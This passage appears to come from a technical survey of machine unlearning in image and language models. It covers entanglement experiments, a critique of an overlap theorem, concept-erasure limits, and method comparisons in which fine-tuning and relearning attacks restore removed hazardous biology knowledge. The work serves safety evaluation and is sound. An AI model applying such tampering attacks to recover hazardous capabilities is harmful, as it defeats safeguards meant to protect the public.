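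Here $\phi_i$ is the network's representation of picture $i$, $\mu_R$ and $\mu_F$ are the averages for the retain set $R$ and the forget set $F$, and $\mu$ is the average for all the pictures. If two sets of equal size keep the same spread but move twice as far apart, the score falls to a quarter. Zhao and colleagues chose forget sets of 3,000 pictures with low, medium and high scores, and every unlearning method they tried did worse on the highly entangled sets than on the less entangled ones. But the sets contained different pictures, and those in the highly entangled sets might have been harder to forget for other reasons. They also found that heavily memorised pictures are harder to unlearn.

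A cleaner test would change only the network and keep the data and unlearning method the same. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) compares models that learned the same facts from one phrasing or from several, but the training text then differs as well as the model.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, came much closer. They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Biology articles, about 3.7 per cent of the text, were the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment served as neighbouring knowledge, and everything else was the retain set. To separate biology from the rest, they used a training method that steers what a model learns from biology articles into a small reserved part of the network.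 They trained one model without this method and applied it to the other five for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of training. They left the reserved part in place afterwards and gave the unlearning methods no information about it.

They checked the separation by averaging each article's activations in the final layer and comparing the resulting sets of points. Besides Zhao and colleagues' score, they used maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how different two distributions are, and the sliced Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points in one set would have to move to match the other. By all three measures, biology moved away from the other subjects as the special training increased. Most of the change came between 40 and 60 per cent, so the six models effectively formed two groups. The separation between neighbouring and retained subjects should have stayed constant,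 but it also grew, by a quarter to a third as much.

Wybitul and colleagues then removed biology from each model with three methods: RMU, weighted gradient ascent and weight divergence regularisation. Weighted gradient ascent resembles GradDiff but concentrates on words that the model predicts confidently. Weight divergence regularisation, from Siddiqui and colleagues' work on image classifiers, trains on the retain set while pushing all the weights away from their original values. Wybitul and colleagues tried four to six settings of each method, with five runs per setting. They stopped a run soon after the model became worse at biology than a model trained without biology articles, because any further loss would be general damage.

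Wybitul and colleagues compared models that had forgotten equally, at the point where prediction loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which means that the typical probability of the correct next token had fallen by about a third. They measured how much the loss on retained text had risen by then, relative to the same model before unlearning. With weighted gradient ascent, this increase was about 4 times as large in the model with ordinary training as in the most separated models. The ratio was about the same with RMU, but only 1.3 with weight divergence regularisation.

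The results are less orderly than those ratios suggest. With weighted gradient ascent, the models fell into the same two groups by damage as they did by separation. With weight divergence regularisation, the differences between models were small and the error ranges overlapped. This method never uses the forget set, which may be why separating biology helped it so little. With RMU, the model that had special training for only 20 per cent of the time did about as well as the most separated ones, although its biology knowledge was still highly entangled.

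Neighbouring subjects are a harder test because none of the methods trained on them. With weighted gradient ascent, the model with ordinary training again suffered about 4 times as much damage as the separated group. Weight divergence regularisation also gave the expected order, but the error ranges overlapped. RMU gave no clear order. It did so little damage to neighbouring subjects that Wybitul and colleagues think any difference may have been too small to detect.

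Because the data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout, neither can explain why some models suffered less damage. This is the best evidence so far that shared structure causes some of the damage, and that two networks trained on the same text can differ in how much other knowledge is harmed when a subject is removed. But the special training may have changed more than entanglement, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. It also concentrates biology in a small group of weights, so part of the benefit could come from where the knowledge is stored rather than how much structure it shares. The measurements came from the final layer, while RMU edited three much earlier layers. The models were also very small, and the unlearning targeted a whole subject. Separating dangerous virology from ordinary virology would require a finer distinction.

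In at least one comparison, the choice of method mattered more than the choice of model. RMU did around a hundredth as much damage to performance on retained text as weight divergence regularisation did, a far larger difference than the 1.3-fold reduction in damage that separation gave weight divergence regularisation. Entanglement therefore does not fix how much damage removing a subject does to a given network, at least when nobody tries to bring the subject back.

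Wybitul and colleagues showed that overlap worsens the balance between forgetting and keeping knowledge, but they ran no relearning attack, so the separated models might relearn biology as quickly as the entangled one. RMU's limited damage to neighbouring knowledge is a particular reason for caution, because relearning attacks on larger models have repeatedly reversed the method's effects.

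## Can it be proved that robust removal must harm neighbouring knowledge?

Experiments can show that removal does more harm to neighbouring knowledge when that knowledge overlaps with the target, but only a proof could show that no future method will avoid this harm. The most direct attempt at a proof concerns image generators. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) calculate how much a robust removal must disturb other concepts, given how far they overlap with the target inside the network. The derivation is short, but the result depends heavily on its assumptions, and "robust" in the theorem means something weaker than surviving a relearning attack.

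### A lower bound from overlap

A text-to-image generator such as Stable Diffusion turns random noise into a picture over a series of steps, guided by a written prompt. Wang and colleagues look at the network's activation at one layer and one of these steps. Here $\Phi(p)$ is the activation that prompt $p$ produces in the original model, and $\hat\Phi(p)$ is the activation it produces after an edit.

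Suppose a developer wants the model to stop drawing horses. The activations of all the prompts that yield a picture of a horse form a region $R_u$ in activation space, and every other concept $c$ has its own region $R_c$. Wang and colleagues thicken each region by adding every point within a distance $\rho$ of it. The overlap coefficient $\kappa$ is the share of the target's thickened region that other concepts also occupy:

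$$\kappa = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\big(R_u^{(\rho)} \cap \bigcup_{c \ne u} R_c^{(\rho)}\big)}{\mathrm{vol}\big(R_u^{(\rho)}\big)}$$

It is 0 if the horse region stands apart from all the others and 1 if the others cover it completely.

A removal is $\varepsilon$-robust if, for every prompt, the edited model draws the target with probability at most $\varepsilon$. If the target is a horse, this includes prompts that never name one, such as a prompt about a jockey at a racetrack. A removal achieves $\gamma$-preservation if it moves the activations of prompts for other concepts by less than $\gamma$ on average, with every concept given equal weight.

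The theorem rests on two stated assumptions. One is smoothness: if two activations are close, the probabilities of drawing a horse are close too. With $g(p)$ and $\hat g(p)$ for that probability before and after the edit, there is a constant $L$ such that

$$|\hat g(p) - g(p)| \le L\,\lVert \hat\Phi(p) - \Phi(p)\rVert$$

and the same holds between two different prompts. The other is minimum displacement: a robust removal moves every activation in the target's region by at least some distance $\Delta$.

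Take a prompt for which the original model always draws a horse, so that $g(p) = 1$. After an $\varepsilon$-robust removal, $\hat g(p)$ is at most $\varepsilon$. The probability has fallen by at least $1-\varepsilon$, and smoothness converts this fall into a distance:

$$\lVert \hat\Phi(p) - \Phi(p)\rVert \ge \frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}$$

This gives a value for $\Delta$. Now consider the prompts for other concepts. Wang and colleagues take at least a share $\kappa$ of them to have activations in the overlap, and take each of those activations to move by at least $\Delta$ as well. The remaining activations move by zero or more, so the average movement is at least $\kappa\Delta$. Substituting for $\Delta$ gives the bound:

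$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

With $\kappa = 0.8$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $L = 2$, the average movement must be at least $0.8 \times 0.95 / 2 = 0.38$. This is a distance in activation space, measured in the units of the layer's activations, not a 38 per cent loss in the model's ability to draw donkeys. Halving $\kappa$ halves the bound, and if $\kappa$ is zero, so is the bound. If $\kappa$ is above zero, no method can achieve both perfect removal and zero disturbance.

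### How much the assumptions contribute

The minimum-displacement assumption follows from smoothness for the target's own prompts, but it is harder to justify for neighbouring prompts. Removing knowledge of horses requires the activations of horse prompts to change. It is not obvious that the activation of a donkey prompt must also change just because it lies near a horse prompt's. A selective method aims to change the horse activations while leaving the donkey activations alone.

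Wang and colleagues rule out such edits by claiming that the minimum displacement in the target's region also holds "by continuity" in its thickened region. But continuity only excludes sudden jumps. The displacement could still shrink from $\Delta$ to zero over the distance $\rho$, so this step assumes the conclusion it is meant to prove.

Smoothness alone supports a weaker result. If a donkey prompt's activation lies within $\rho$ of a horse prompt's, the original model must draw a horse in response to the donkey prompt with a probability of at least $1 - L\rho$. A robust removal has to cut this to $\varepsilon$, so it must move the donkey prompt's activation by at least

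$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L} - \rho$$

In the worked case, this is 0.375 if $\rho$ is 0.1, and there is no guarantee once $\rho$ reaches 0.475. The weaker bound needs no extra assumption about neighbours, but it holds only because the supposed donkey prompt was already producing horses.

The proof also has to convert a share of volume into an average over prompts. The coefficient $\kappa$ measures how much of the target's region other concepts cover, but the average depends on what share of the other concepts' prompts fall inside the overlap. For example, if a small hazardous topic lay entirely inside the region for general virology, $\kappa$ would be 1, yet perhaps only one virology prompt in a thousand would fall in the overlap. The average movement would then need to be only a thousandth of $\Delta$.

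Wang and colleagues bridge this gap in an appendix by assuming that prompts for other concepts land in the overlap with a probability of at least $\kappa$. Their experiments cast doubt on this assumption. For horses, they estimate $\kappa$ at 0.81, find seven neighbouring concepts, and report negligible overlap with anything else. Their classifier uses 65 labels, so the seven neighbours make up about 11 per cent of the other 64. Even if every prompt for those neighbours fell in the overlap, the share of prompts in the overlap across all 64 concepts could not be much above 0.11, and the bound would be about seven times smaller.

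### Thirteen methods on one image generator

The pattern the proof predicts might hold in practice whether or not the proof is sound. Wang and colleagues tested thirteen removal methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4, removing dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles one at a time. To estimate $\kappa$, they recorded activations for 50 prompts per concept and calculated the fraction of the target's activations that were as close to some neighbouring concept's activation as the target's activations typically are to one another. The estimate was 0.27 for castles and between 0.77 and 0.89 for the four animals.

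They then generated pictures from prompts that named the target, prompts that only hinted at it, prompts for neighbouring concepts and prompts for unrelated ones. A classifier assigned one label to each picture. Neighbour preservation is the classifier's accuracy on the neighbours' pictures as a percentage of its accuracy on the original model's. These are the averages over the five targets for five of the methods:

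| Method | Type | Target absent when named (%) | Target drawn from hints (%) | Neighbour preservation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEREO | Fine-tuning against adversarial prompts | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| SLD | Guidance during generation | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | Fine-tuning against adversarial prompts | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 |
| UCE | Direct calculation of new weights | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 |
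| SEOT | Change to the encoded prompt | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 |

The original model drew the target from 58.7 per cent of the hints. STEREO nearly eliminates the target but also loses most of the neighbours. SEOT keeps the neighbours but still draws the target about a quarter of the time. None of the thirteen methods averaged both above 90 per cent on removing the named target and above 80 per cent on preserving its neighbours. TRUST came closest, with 94.2 per cent on removal and 76.4 per cent on preservation.

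The contrast between STEREO and SEOT exaggerates the tradeoff, however. STEREO's robustness did not require so much damage, since SLD leaked less and preserved more than three times as much. UCE leaked less than half as often as SEOT and preserved slightly more, though it was a little worse at removing the named target and its results varied widely between targets. A tradeoff remains among the better methods, since preservation rises along with leakage from SLD to AdvUnlearn to UCE.

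The damage from STEREO also grew with the estimated overlap, $\kappa$. In order of increasing $\kappa$, neighbour preservation was 32.0 per cent for castles, 27.6 for cats, 14.7 for horses, 13.8 for bears and 1.8 for dogs. Five further targets fitted the trend less closely. For example, STEREO preserved less for snakes (25.1 per cent) than for cats, although $\kappa$ is 0.37 for snakes and 0.77 for cats.

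Of the combinations of method and target for which Wang and colleagues give separate results, only three passed both the 90 and the 80 per cent marks. Two involved castles and one involved snakes, the two targets with the lowest $\kappa$. SEOT removed 98.0 per cent of castles and preserved 98.2 per cent of their neighbours. Estimating $\kappa$ requires only the original model, so a developer could do it before attempting any removal.

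These results are harder to interpret because some of the neighbours are instances of the target. The neighbours for "dog" were puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, which are all dogs. A model that had lost the concept of a dog should be unable to draw a labrador, so STEREO's score of 1.8 partly reflects successful removal. The overlap for horses also comes almost entirely from mares and ponies, whereas the neighbours for castles included palaces and cathedrals, which are not castles. The inclusion of instances cannot be the whole explanation, because the neighbours for "snake" were all snakes and its $\kappa$ was still low. For hazardous knowledge, the case that matters is a neighbour that is not an instance of the target, such as general virology when the target is weapons-relevant virology.

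These experiments also suggest that a lower bound on how far the neighbours' activations move does not establish a lower bound on lost ability. Smoothness limits how much an ability can change when activations move a given distance, but it sets no minimum, so a large movement might do no visible harm. With dogs as the target, ESD, a simpler fine-tuning method, moved the neighbours' activations by 235.4 on average and preserved 93.5 per cent of the neighbours, while STEREO moved them by 257.0 and preserved 1.8 per cent. With castles as the target, STEREO moved the neighbours' activations less than ESD did, 75.9 against 128.4, but preserved only 32.0 per cent of the neighbours, against 83.0 per cent for ESD.

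The theorem works better as a prediction about movement alone. From castles to dogs, $\kappa$ grows 3.3-fold and STEREO's displacement of the neighbours grows 3.4-fold, close to the proportional relationship in the bound. But four of the five targets have $\kappa$ between 0.77 and 0.89, so this is nearly a comparison of two points.

### From one layer of an image generator to a language model

A bound derived at one layer limits only edits that act through that layer. If a developer changes later layers, the activations at an earlier one do not change, but the output can still change completely. No finite $L$ then satisfies the smoothness assumption. Wang and colleagues describe $L$ as an effective constant for the whole network, which includes the effect of changes in other layers. $L$ therefore depends on the edit, so the bound cannot rule out untried edits. SEOT, for example, removed castles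 almost entirely but produced no measurable displacement at the layer where they measured it. The same problem applies to language models, because *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* used unlearning that acted mainly on the later layers.

The overlap also depends on the network. The estimated overlap for castles was 0.27 in Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 0.72 in a later model, SDXL. ESD removed dogs about equally well from three generators, at 75 to 78 per cent, but preservation of neighbouring concepts was 93.5 per cent in Stable Diffusion v1.4, 77.1 in SDXL and 35.6 in FLUX. Wybitul and colleagues similarly found that a language model's training affects how much damage a later removal does. So even if the theorem were proved without gaps, it would limit only what an edit can do to a given trained network, and different training might still avoid the tradeoff.

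Wang and colleagues suggest that similar limits may apply to language models, but they did not test any models of this kind. Testing them would first require defining a subject's region, which is harder when an answer about virology depends on the activations of many tokens at once.

Finally, the theorem covers robustness to prompts but not to retraining. Its definition keeps the edited weights fixed and varies only the prompt, and none of the thirteen tests included a relearning attack. A removal could meet the definition and still be easy to reverse, since Reisizadeh and colleagues proved that an answer can disappear from a model's output while remaining in its activations. A removal that survives retraining should normally withstand prompts too, so a valid bound would also apply to it. But the bound is the same for a shallow removal and a lasting one that leak equally often, so it gives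 no reason to expect the lasting one to do more damage.

### When erasing a concept has to cost something

An older line of research concerns how much information survives when someone erases a concept from a set of representations. For instance, a company might want to share numerical summaries of job applications without revealing the applicants' gender. The limits in this setting are exact, and they are milder than one might expect from the overlap theorem.

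In *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025), $X$ is the original representation, $A$ is the concept and $Z$ is the representation after erasure. Erasure is perfect if $Z$ reveals nothing about $A$, so that $I(Z;A) = 0$. The measure of utility is $I(Z;X)$, the amount of information that $Z$ retains about the original. A standard identity splits it into three parts:

$$I(Z;X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X\mid A) - I(Z;A\mid X)$$

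The first part is zero because the erasure is perfect. The last is zero because the erasure procedure sees only $X$, so $Z$ cannot contain anything about $A$ that $X$ lacks. What remains cannot exceed the uncertainty about $X$ once $A$ is known, written $H(X\mid A)$:

$$I(Z;X) \le H(X\mid A)$$

The analysis assumes that no representation belongs to two groups, so $X$ determines $A$ and the total information in $X$ is $H(A) + H(X\mid A)$. The only unavoidable loss is therefore $H(A)$, the information in the concept itself.

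Suppose there are four equally likely representations, two for women and two for men. Each carries two bits, one of which is gender. An erasure procedure can map the first woman and the first man to output 1, and the second woman and the second man to output 2. Gender cannot be inferred from the output, but the other bit is kept, which is the most any procedure can keep while fully erasing gender.

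The pairing works because the two groups have matching probabilities. If one group instead split evenly between its two members and the other split 75 to 25, the same pairing would leak, because output 1 would be more common in one group. A procedure that always sends the same representation to the same output can reach the ceiling only if the groups' distributions are permutations of one another. To avoid leaking in this example, such a procedure would have to merge everything into a single output, which would lose all the information.

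A random mapping can avoid even this loss. In the evenly split group, the first member maps to output 1, and the second maps to output 2 or 3 with equal probability. In the other group, the common member maps to output 1 two-thirds of the time and to output 2 otherwise, and the rare member maps to output 3. Both groups then produce the three outputs in the proportions 2:1:1, and within each group every output identifies a single member. A good procedure is harder to find in larger cases. On synthetic data with unequal groups, the method in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* erased the concept completely but fell short of the ceiling.

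Erasing a concept harms other knowledge when the concept is correlated with something worth keeping. Suppose a legitimate label agrees with the unwanted one 90 per cent of the time, and each is equally likely to be yes or no. Anyone who can read the legitimate label can then guess the unwanted one with 90 per cent accuracy, so perfect erasure must remove some of the information about the legitimate label. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) makes the same point about tasks and concepts in neural networks.

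The harm to other knowledge also depends on what kind of predictor might be used to recover the concept. A method called LEACE prevents any linear predictor from recovering it, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE makes the smallest average squared change possible for a method of its kind. Nonlinear predictors may still recover the concept. In the synthetic tests in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, linear methods such as LEACE kept most of the useful information but leaked information about the concept, while earlier nonlinear methods erased the concept but lost much of the useful information. The paper's new method avoided this apparent tradeoff between selectivity and robustness when the groups had matching distributions, erasing the concept perfectly while keeping as much useful information as possible.

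Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tracked how much task performance is lost as erasure proceeds. Their method gradually changes the representations to reduce their statistical dependence on the unwanted attribute while preserving what a chosen task needs. It kept more task performance than earlier methods at every level of erasure. Erasure also reduced performance less in more capable language models, whose representations are better disentangled. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) obtains guarantees against nonlinear recovery by requiring that the erased representation be independent of the concept and that a decoder be able to rebuild the original representation from the erased one and the concept. If the decoder rebuilds it exactly, erasure has removed only the concept.

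These results apply when people receive a fixed set of representations but not the network that produced them. Users of an open-weight model can retrain it, so perfect erasure at one layer would not guarantee lasting removal. The results also concern labels such as gender, which divide representations into groups, and a body of knowledge is not a label of this kind. The results still show that complete erasure need not damage everything that shares a representation with the target.

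*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves another limit, one that does not depend on overlap. It applies to methods that receive only the trained model and the forget set, such as gradient ascent. Suppose a learner stores only the smallest positive example in its data. It stores 3 after training on 3, 5 and 9, and also after training on 3, 8 and 9. If a developer then deletes the 3, the correct answer is 5 in the first case and 8 in the second, but the unlearning method has the same inputs both times and cannot tell which is right. Ordinary training has discarded information that the deletion needs. Keeping the rest of the data solves the problem, so the result limits unlearning without a retain set and is not evidence that robust removal must harm neighbouring knowledge.

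### Rebuilding knowledge from permitted parts

Another argument that robust removal must harm neighbouring knowledge depends on logic rather than on how a network stores knowledge. If someone can work out the forbidden knowledge from permitted knowledge, removing only the forbidden part achieves little. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a cat is anything with ears, eyes and a tail; a tiger is a big, striped cat; and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Suppose a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. The model still knows about cats, size and stripes, so a user can define a tiger in the prompt and ask questions about it. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove some of the concepts that define a tiger, and if stripes were removed, the model could no longer reason about zebras.

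Shumailov and colleagues argue that even exact unlearning fails here, because a model that had never encountered tigers could follow the same definition. They conclude that developers also need to filter what users ask and what models answer. Their argument is conceptual, and they ran no experiments.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) gives evidence that models can also combine scattered information during training. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model only on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it, without seeing the distances again or writing out its reasoning. A model may therefore learn a fact even if every explicit statement of it is removed from the training data. But this model already knew about Paris and only had to identify it, which is much easier than working out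 a long technical procedure from general science.

In the example, the removal of tigers succeeds by the standard of the oracle model. The argument gives a reason to doubt that the oracle itself is safe, so it is relevant to the strongest version of the tradeoff claim. How often legitimate knowledge is enough to derive the dangerous part is an empirical question. A user who has to supply an expert definition before the model can help must already have some of the expertise, and some practical knowledge may not follow from general principles.

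Even where the parts are sufficient for the conclusion, a developer only needs to remove enough of them to break every route to it. In the animal example, removing "tail" would block both cats and tigers but leave zebras unaffected.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, make this idea precise. Let $\mathcal K$ be the set of facts a model knows, $\mathcal R$ a set of logical rules, and $\Omega(\mathcal K,\mathcal R)$ everything that follows from those facts under those rules. Removing a set of facts $U$ deeply unlearns a target fact $k$ if

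$$k \notin \Omega(\mathcal K\setminus U,\,\mathcal R)$$

The removal is minimal if no smaller part of $U$ would have been enough. In one of the paper's examples, the target fact is that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. The model also knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. Under the paper's rules, these two facts together imply the target. Removing the target and either of the other two facts prevents the target from being deduced this way.

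Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and connected the relationships with 48 rules. For more than half of the relationships, their search found between 6 and 17 minimal sets of facts to remove, so a developer could usually choose which facts to give up. They used four unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, to remove single facts from four language models. The methods removed the target itself with little other damage. When Wu and colleagues also required that the target could not be deduced, the methods either left too many supporting facts in place or lost more than 20 per cent of the irrelevant ones, although larger models did better.

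These failures do not show that the harm is unavoidable, because the minimal sets exist and the methods did not find them. More recently, *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) searches for the facts that support a target and selects which of them to remove, and *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) provides a benchmark for leakage through several types of logical inference. But even removing only a minimal set can delete a fact that someone might have wanted to keep, such as Xavier's relationship to Wyatt. Wu and colleagues' accuracy score does not count this loss, because it covers only facts outside the minimal set. Blocking a hazardous conclusion would do little harm if one of the steps leading to it had few legitimate uses, but a lot if ordinary virology depended on all of them.

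## How do existing methods compare when damage and recovery are both measured?

No one has yet proved that lasting removal must harm neighbouring knowledge, so the case for a tradeoff rests mainly on comparisons between methods. The results of these comparisons depend a great deal on how much damage the researchers allow each method to do, how hard they try to recover the removed knowledge, and which questions they use to measure damage and recovery.

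### Giving every method the same budget

Most removal methods have a setting for strength, and stronger removal usually does more damage, so comparing a weak run of one method with a strong run of another is misleading. A fairer test is to run every method at several strengths and compare the runs that keep damage within the same limit.

The amount of damage allowed still matters, as an invented example shows. Three methods each remove a hazardous subject from a model that originally answered 65 per cent of the questions on it correctly, where guessing would score 25 per cent. Each entry below is the lowest post-attack score on that subject that a method can reach while lowering the model's score on a general virology exam by no more than the stated number of points.

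| Method | Budget of 1 point | Budget of 5 points | Budget of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 48 | 47 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 38 |
| C | 64 | 58 | 28 |

A is the best method and C the worst with a budget of 1 point, B is the best with 5 points, and C is the best and A the worst with 10. The best entries in the three columns (50, 40 and 28) form the frontier. Researchers who ran each method at only one strength could not tell whether the order would change at other strengths.

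In *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*, Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) removed knowledge of invented authors from a small model, GPT-2 Medium, then tried to draw it out with reworded and indirect prompts. A method from *GRU* (2025) leaked answers on 38.13 per cent of these prompts, and their own method on 46.83 per cent. But they accept only models whose perplexity on retained text stays below 10, and GRU had raised it to 79.11. Their method therefore ranks above GRU only because of this limit.

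Researchers can also bring finished models to a common level of damage. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) does this by blending the weights from before and after unlearning:

$$\theta_{\text{blend}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}$$

The blend is the original model at $\alpha = 0$ and the unlearned model at $\alpha = 1$. The researchers lower $\alpha$ until performance on retained material is close to its original level, then compare how much each method has removed. *GRU* applies the same calibration at three levels, with models keeping 85, 90 or 95 per cent of their performance. Blending takes little compute, but a blended model may be worse than one unlearned at a lower strength from the start.

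*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) calibrates its main comparison so that models keep at least 95 per cent of reference performance. One of its measures also limits the attacker by counting a recovered score only if the attacked model still has at least 90 per cent of reference performance, because recovered knowledge is of little use in a badly damaged model.

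### Making the attack strong enough

A weak attack can make a fragile removal look robust. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate of a relearning attack on models that had unlearned some of TOFU's fictional authors. They measured extraction strength, which runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of an answer that a model can finish given the opening words. Their method, forget-retain pruning (FRP), zeroes the weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the retain set.

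At the lowest learning rate, RMU's post-attack score was 0.047 and FRP's was 0.095, so RMU looked more robust. Doubling the learning rate raised RMU's score to 0.461 but FRP's to only 0.120. At the highest rate, both scores were near 0.13, but the attack had also damaged the models. Chen and colleagues conclude that a setting in which the attack recovers no removed knowledge from any method does not test robustness. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for such tests, addresses this by tuning each attack separately to each model. *TamperBench* finds that current defences added during safety training largely fail against these tuned attacks.

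The ranking of methods can also depend on the kind of attack. According to *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), methods that drive a model's predictions away from the originals tend to hold up better when an attacker retrains on part of the forget set, while methods that disturb internal representations tend to hold up better against training on unrelated tasks. A developer who releases the weights cannot control which attack a user will try, so the relevant figure is the worst result across several attacks.

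Robustness should also be judged by the score after the attack, not by the change from the score before it. Chen and colleagues added random noise to Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, which lowered its score on the WMDP cyber questions only from 58.3 to 56.2 per cent. The attack, retraining on retained material, lowered the score further to 53.5. By the change alone, the noisy model looks more robust than the one treated with FRP, which went from 42.9 to 41.7, but the noise had removed almost nothing for the attack to restore. Xiao and colleagues avoid this problem by saving a model after every pass of unlearning, attacking each one, and comparing models that had forgotten equally before the attack.

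Testing on held-out questions, as Deeb and Roger do, separates recovery from new learning. When an attack trains on the forget set, researchers need to compare the results with an oracle model that never trained on that data. Chen and colleagues found that after ten passes of such an attack, the oracle's extraction strength reached 0.365, compared with 0.752 for FRP's model, 0.820 for NPO's and 0.999 for RMU's. Part of each unlearned model's score is therefore new learning, but all three models had retained knowledge that helped them relearn the forget set.

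### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these comparisons to cover both damage and recovery, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of the model during each method's training. They added one public model, for a total of 65, and tested each model with eleven attacks. Five attacks used only prompts, and six tampered with the model's weights or activations.

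To pick one version per method, they combined removal and damage into a single score. With $W$ for accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, $U$ for general usefulness, $M$ for the original model and $M'$ for the unlearned one,

$$S = \frac{[W(M)-W(M')]-[U(M)-U(M')]}{W(M)-0.25}$$

A score of 1 means that accuracy has fallen to the level of guessing without any drop in $U$. Half of $U$ comes from MT-Bench, which grades long written answers and so detects a loss of fluency. The other half comes from two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and AGIEval. Representation rerouting, which changes the model's internal representations of hazardous text, scored 0.96. TAR, which trains the model against simulated relearning attacks, scored 0.09. It lowered $W$ by 0.42 but also lowered $U$ by 0.38.

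The results for six of the eight methods, with the original model for comparison, were:

| Model | Hazardous biology (%) | After strongest tampering attack (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 71 | 64 | 7.8 |
| PB&J | 31 | 64 | 63 | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 66 | 61 | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24 | 71 | 59 | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26 | 57 | 59 | 6.8 |
| GradDiff | 25 | 67 | 52 | 1.3 |
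| TAR | 28 | 36 | 54 | 1.2 |

For every method that kept the model useful, attacks reversed more than 30 percentage points of the knowledge removal. The fine-tuning attacks needed at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and a single step restored more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR resisted eight of the nine fine-tuning attacks, but it left the model barely able to write fluently.

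The results for PB&J and TAR fit a tradeoff. PB&J did the least damage and its effect was easy to reverse, while TAR did severe damage and its effect lasted. But GradDiff did almost as much damage as TAR and its removal was as fragile as PB&J's, so damage alone does not make a removal last. The table also shows only one version of each method. Che and colleagues chose the version with the highest score $S$, which they calculated before any attack, so they would have passed over a slightly more damaging version of RMU or rerouting even if it had been much more robust.

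The same experiments show that resistance to prompts is a poor substitute for resistance to retraining. The best prompt-based attack raised the rerouted model's hazardous score only from 26 to 28 per cent, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66 per cent.

### The "impossible triangle"

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, published in August 2026, describes a three-way conflict between forgetting, robustness and general ability. Its benchmark covers six removal methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, using facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. It includes direct questions and six kinds of question that need several steps. These involve following a chain of facts, applying a general rule to a case, working from an alias instead of a name, finding what two things have in common, eliminating alternatives, or reasoning backwards from something false. For example, if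 a model should have forgotten that Louis Joseph was a French citizen, a chain question would be on which continent he held citizenship.

Forgetting is the proportional fall in accuracy, so a drop from 80 to 20 per cent counts as 75 per cent forgetting. Three tests then measure how many of the lost answers can be recovered by sampling several replies instead of taking the most likely one, repeating key words from the question, or quantising the model, a common way of shrinking it by rounding its weights. Robustness is 100 per cent minus the highest recovery rate.

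No method did well on all three measures, which the paper calls an "impossible triangle". Its main example is PALU, which flattens the model's predictions at a few key words. On Llama and the Wikidata facts, the paper reports 93.0 per cent forgetting and 87.1 per cent robustness for PALU, but the model kept only 49.9 per cent of its original score on a test of general reasoning. With RMU, the model kept 99.2 per cent of that score but forgot much less, and the forgetting was easy to reverse.

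The 93.0 figure does not match the paper's detailed results, in which PALU's forgetting on Llama is 21.0 per cent for direct questions and between −26.0 and 80.6 for the six other kinds, with an average of about 39. (A negative figure means that accuracy rose.) The highest forgetting figure for any method, model or kind of question is 88.6, for gradient ascent. The robustness figure does match, since PALU's highest recovery rate on Llama is 12.9 per cent. The 49.9 cannot be confirmed because the tables have no reasoning scores. If the detailed forgetting results are right, PALU halved the model's reasoning and still left most direct questions answerable, which makes it a poor method rather than one extreme of a three-way tradeoff.

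PALU's robustness also falls to 38.4 per cent on Qwen3-14B and 52.7 per cent on Qwen3-32B. Recovery can vary widely between tests, so it is useful to run several. Another method shifts the model's attention away from the forgotten words. On Qwen3-32B, quantisation recovered at most 4 per cent of what this method had removed and repeating key words recovered nothing, but sampling recovered about 91 per cent.

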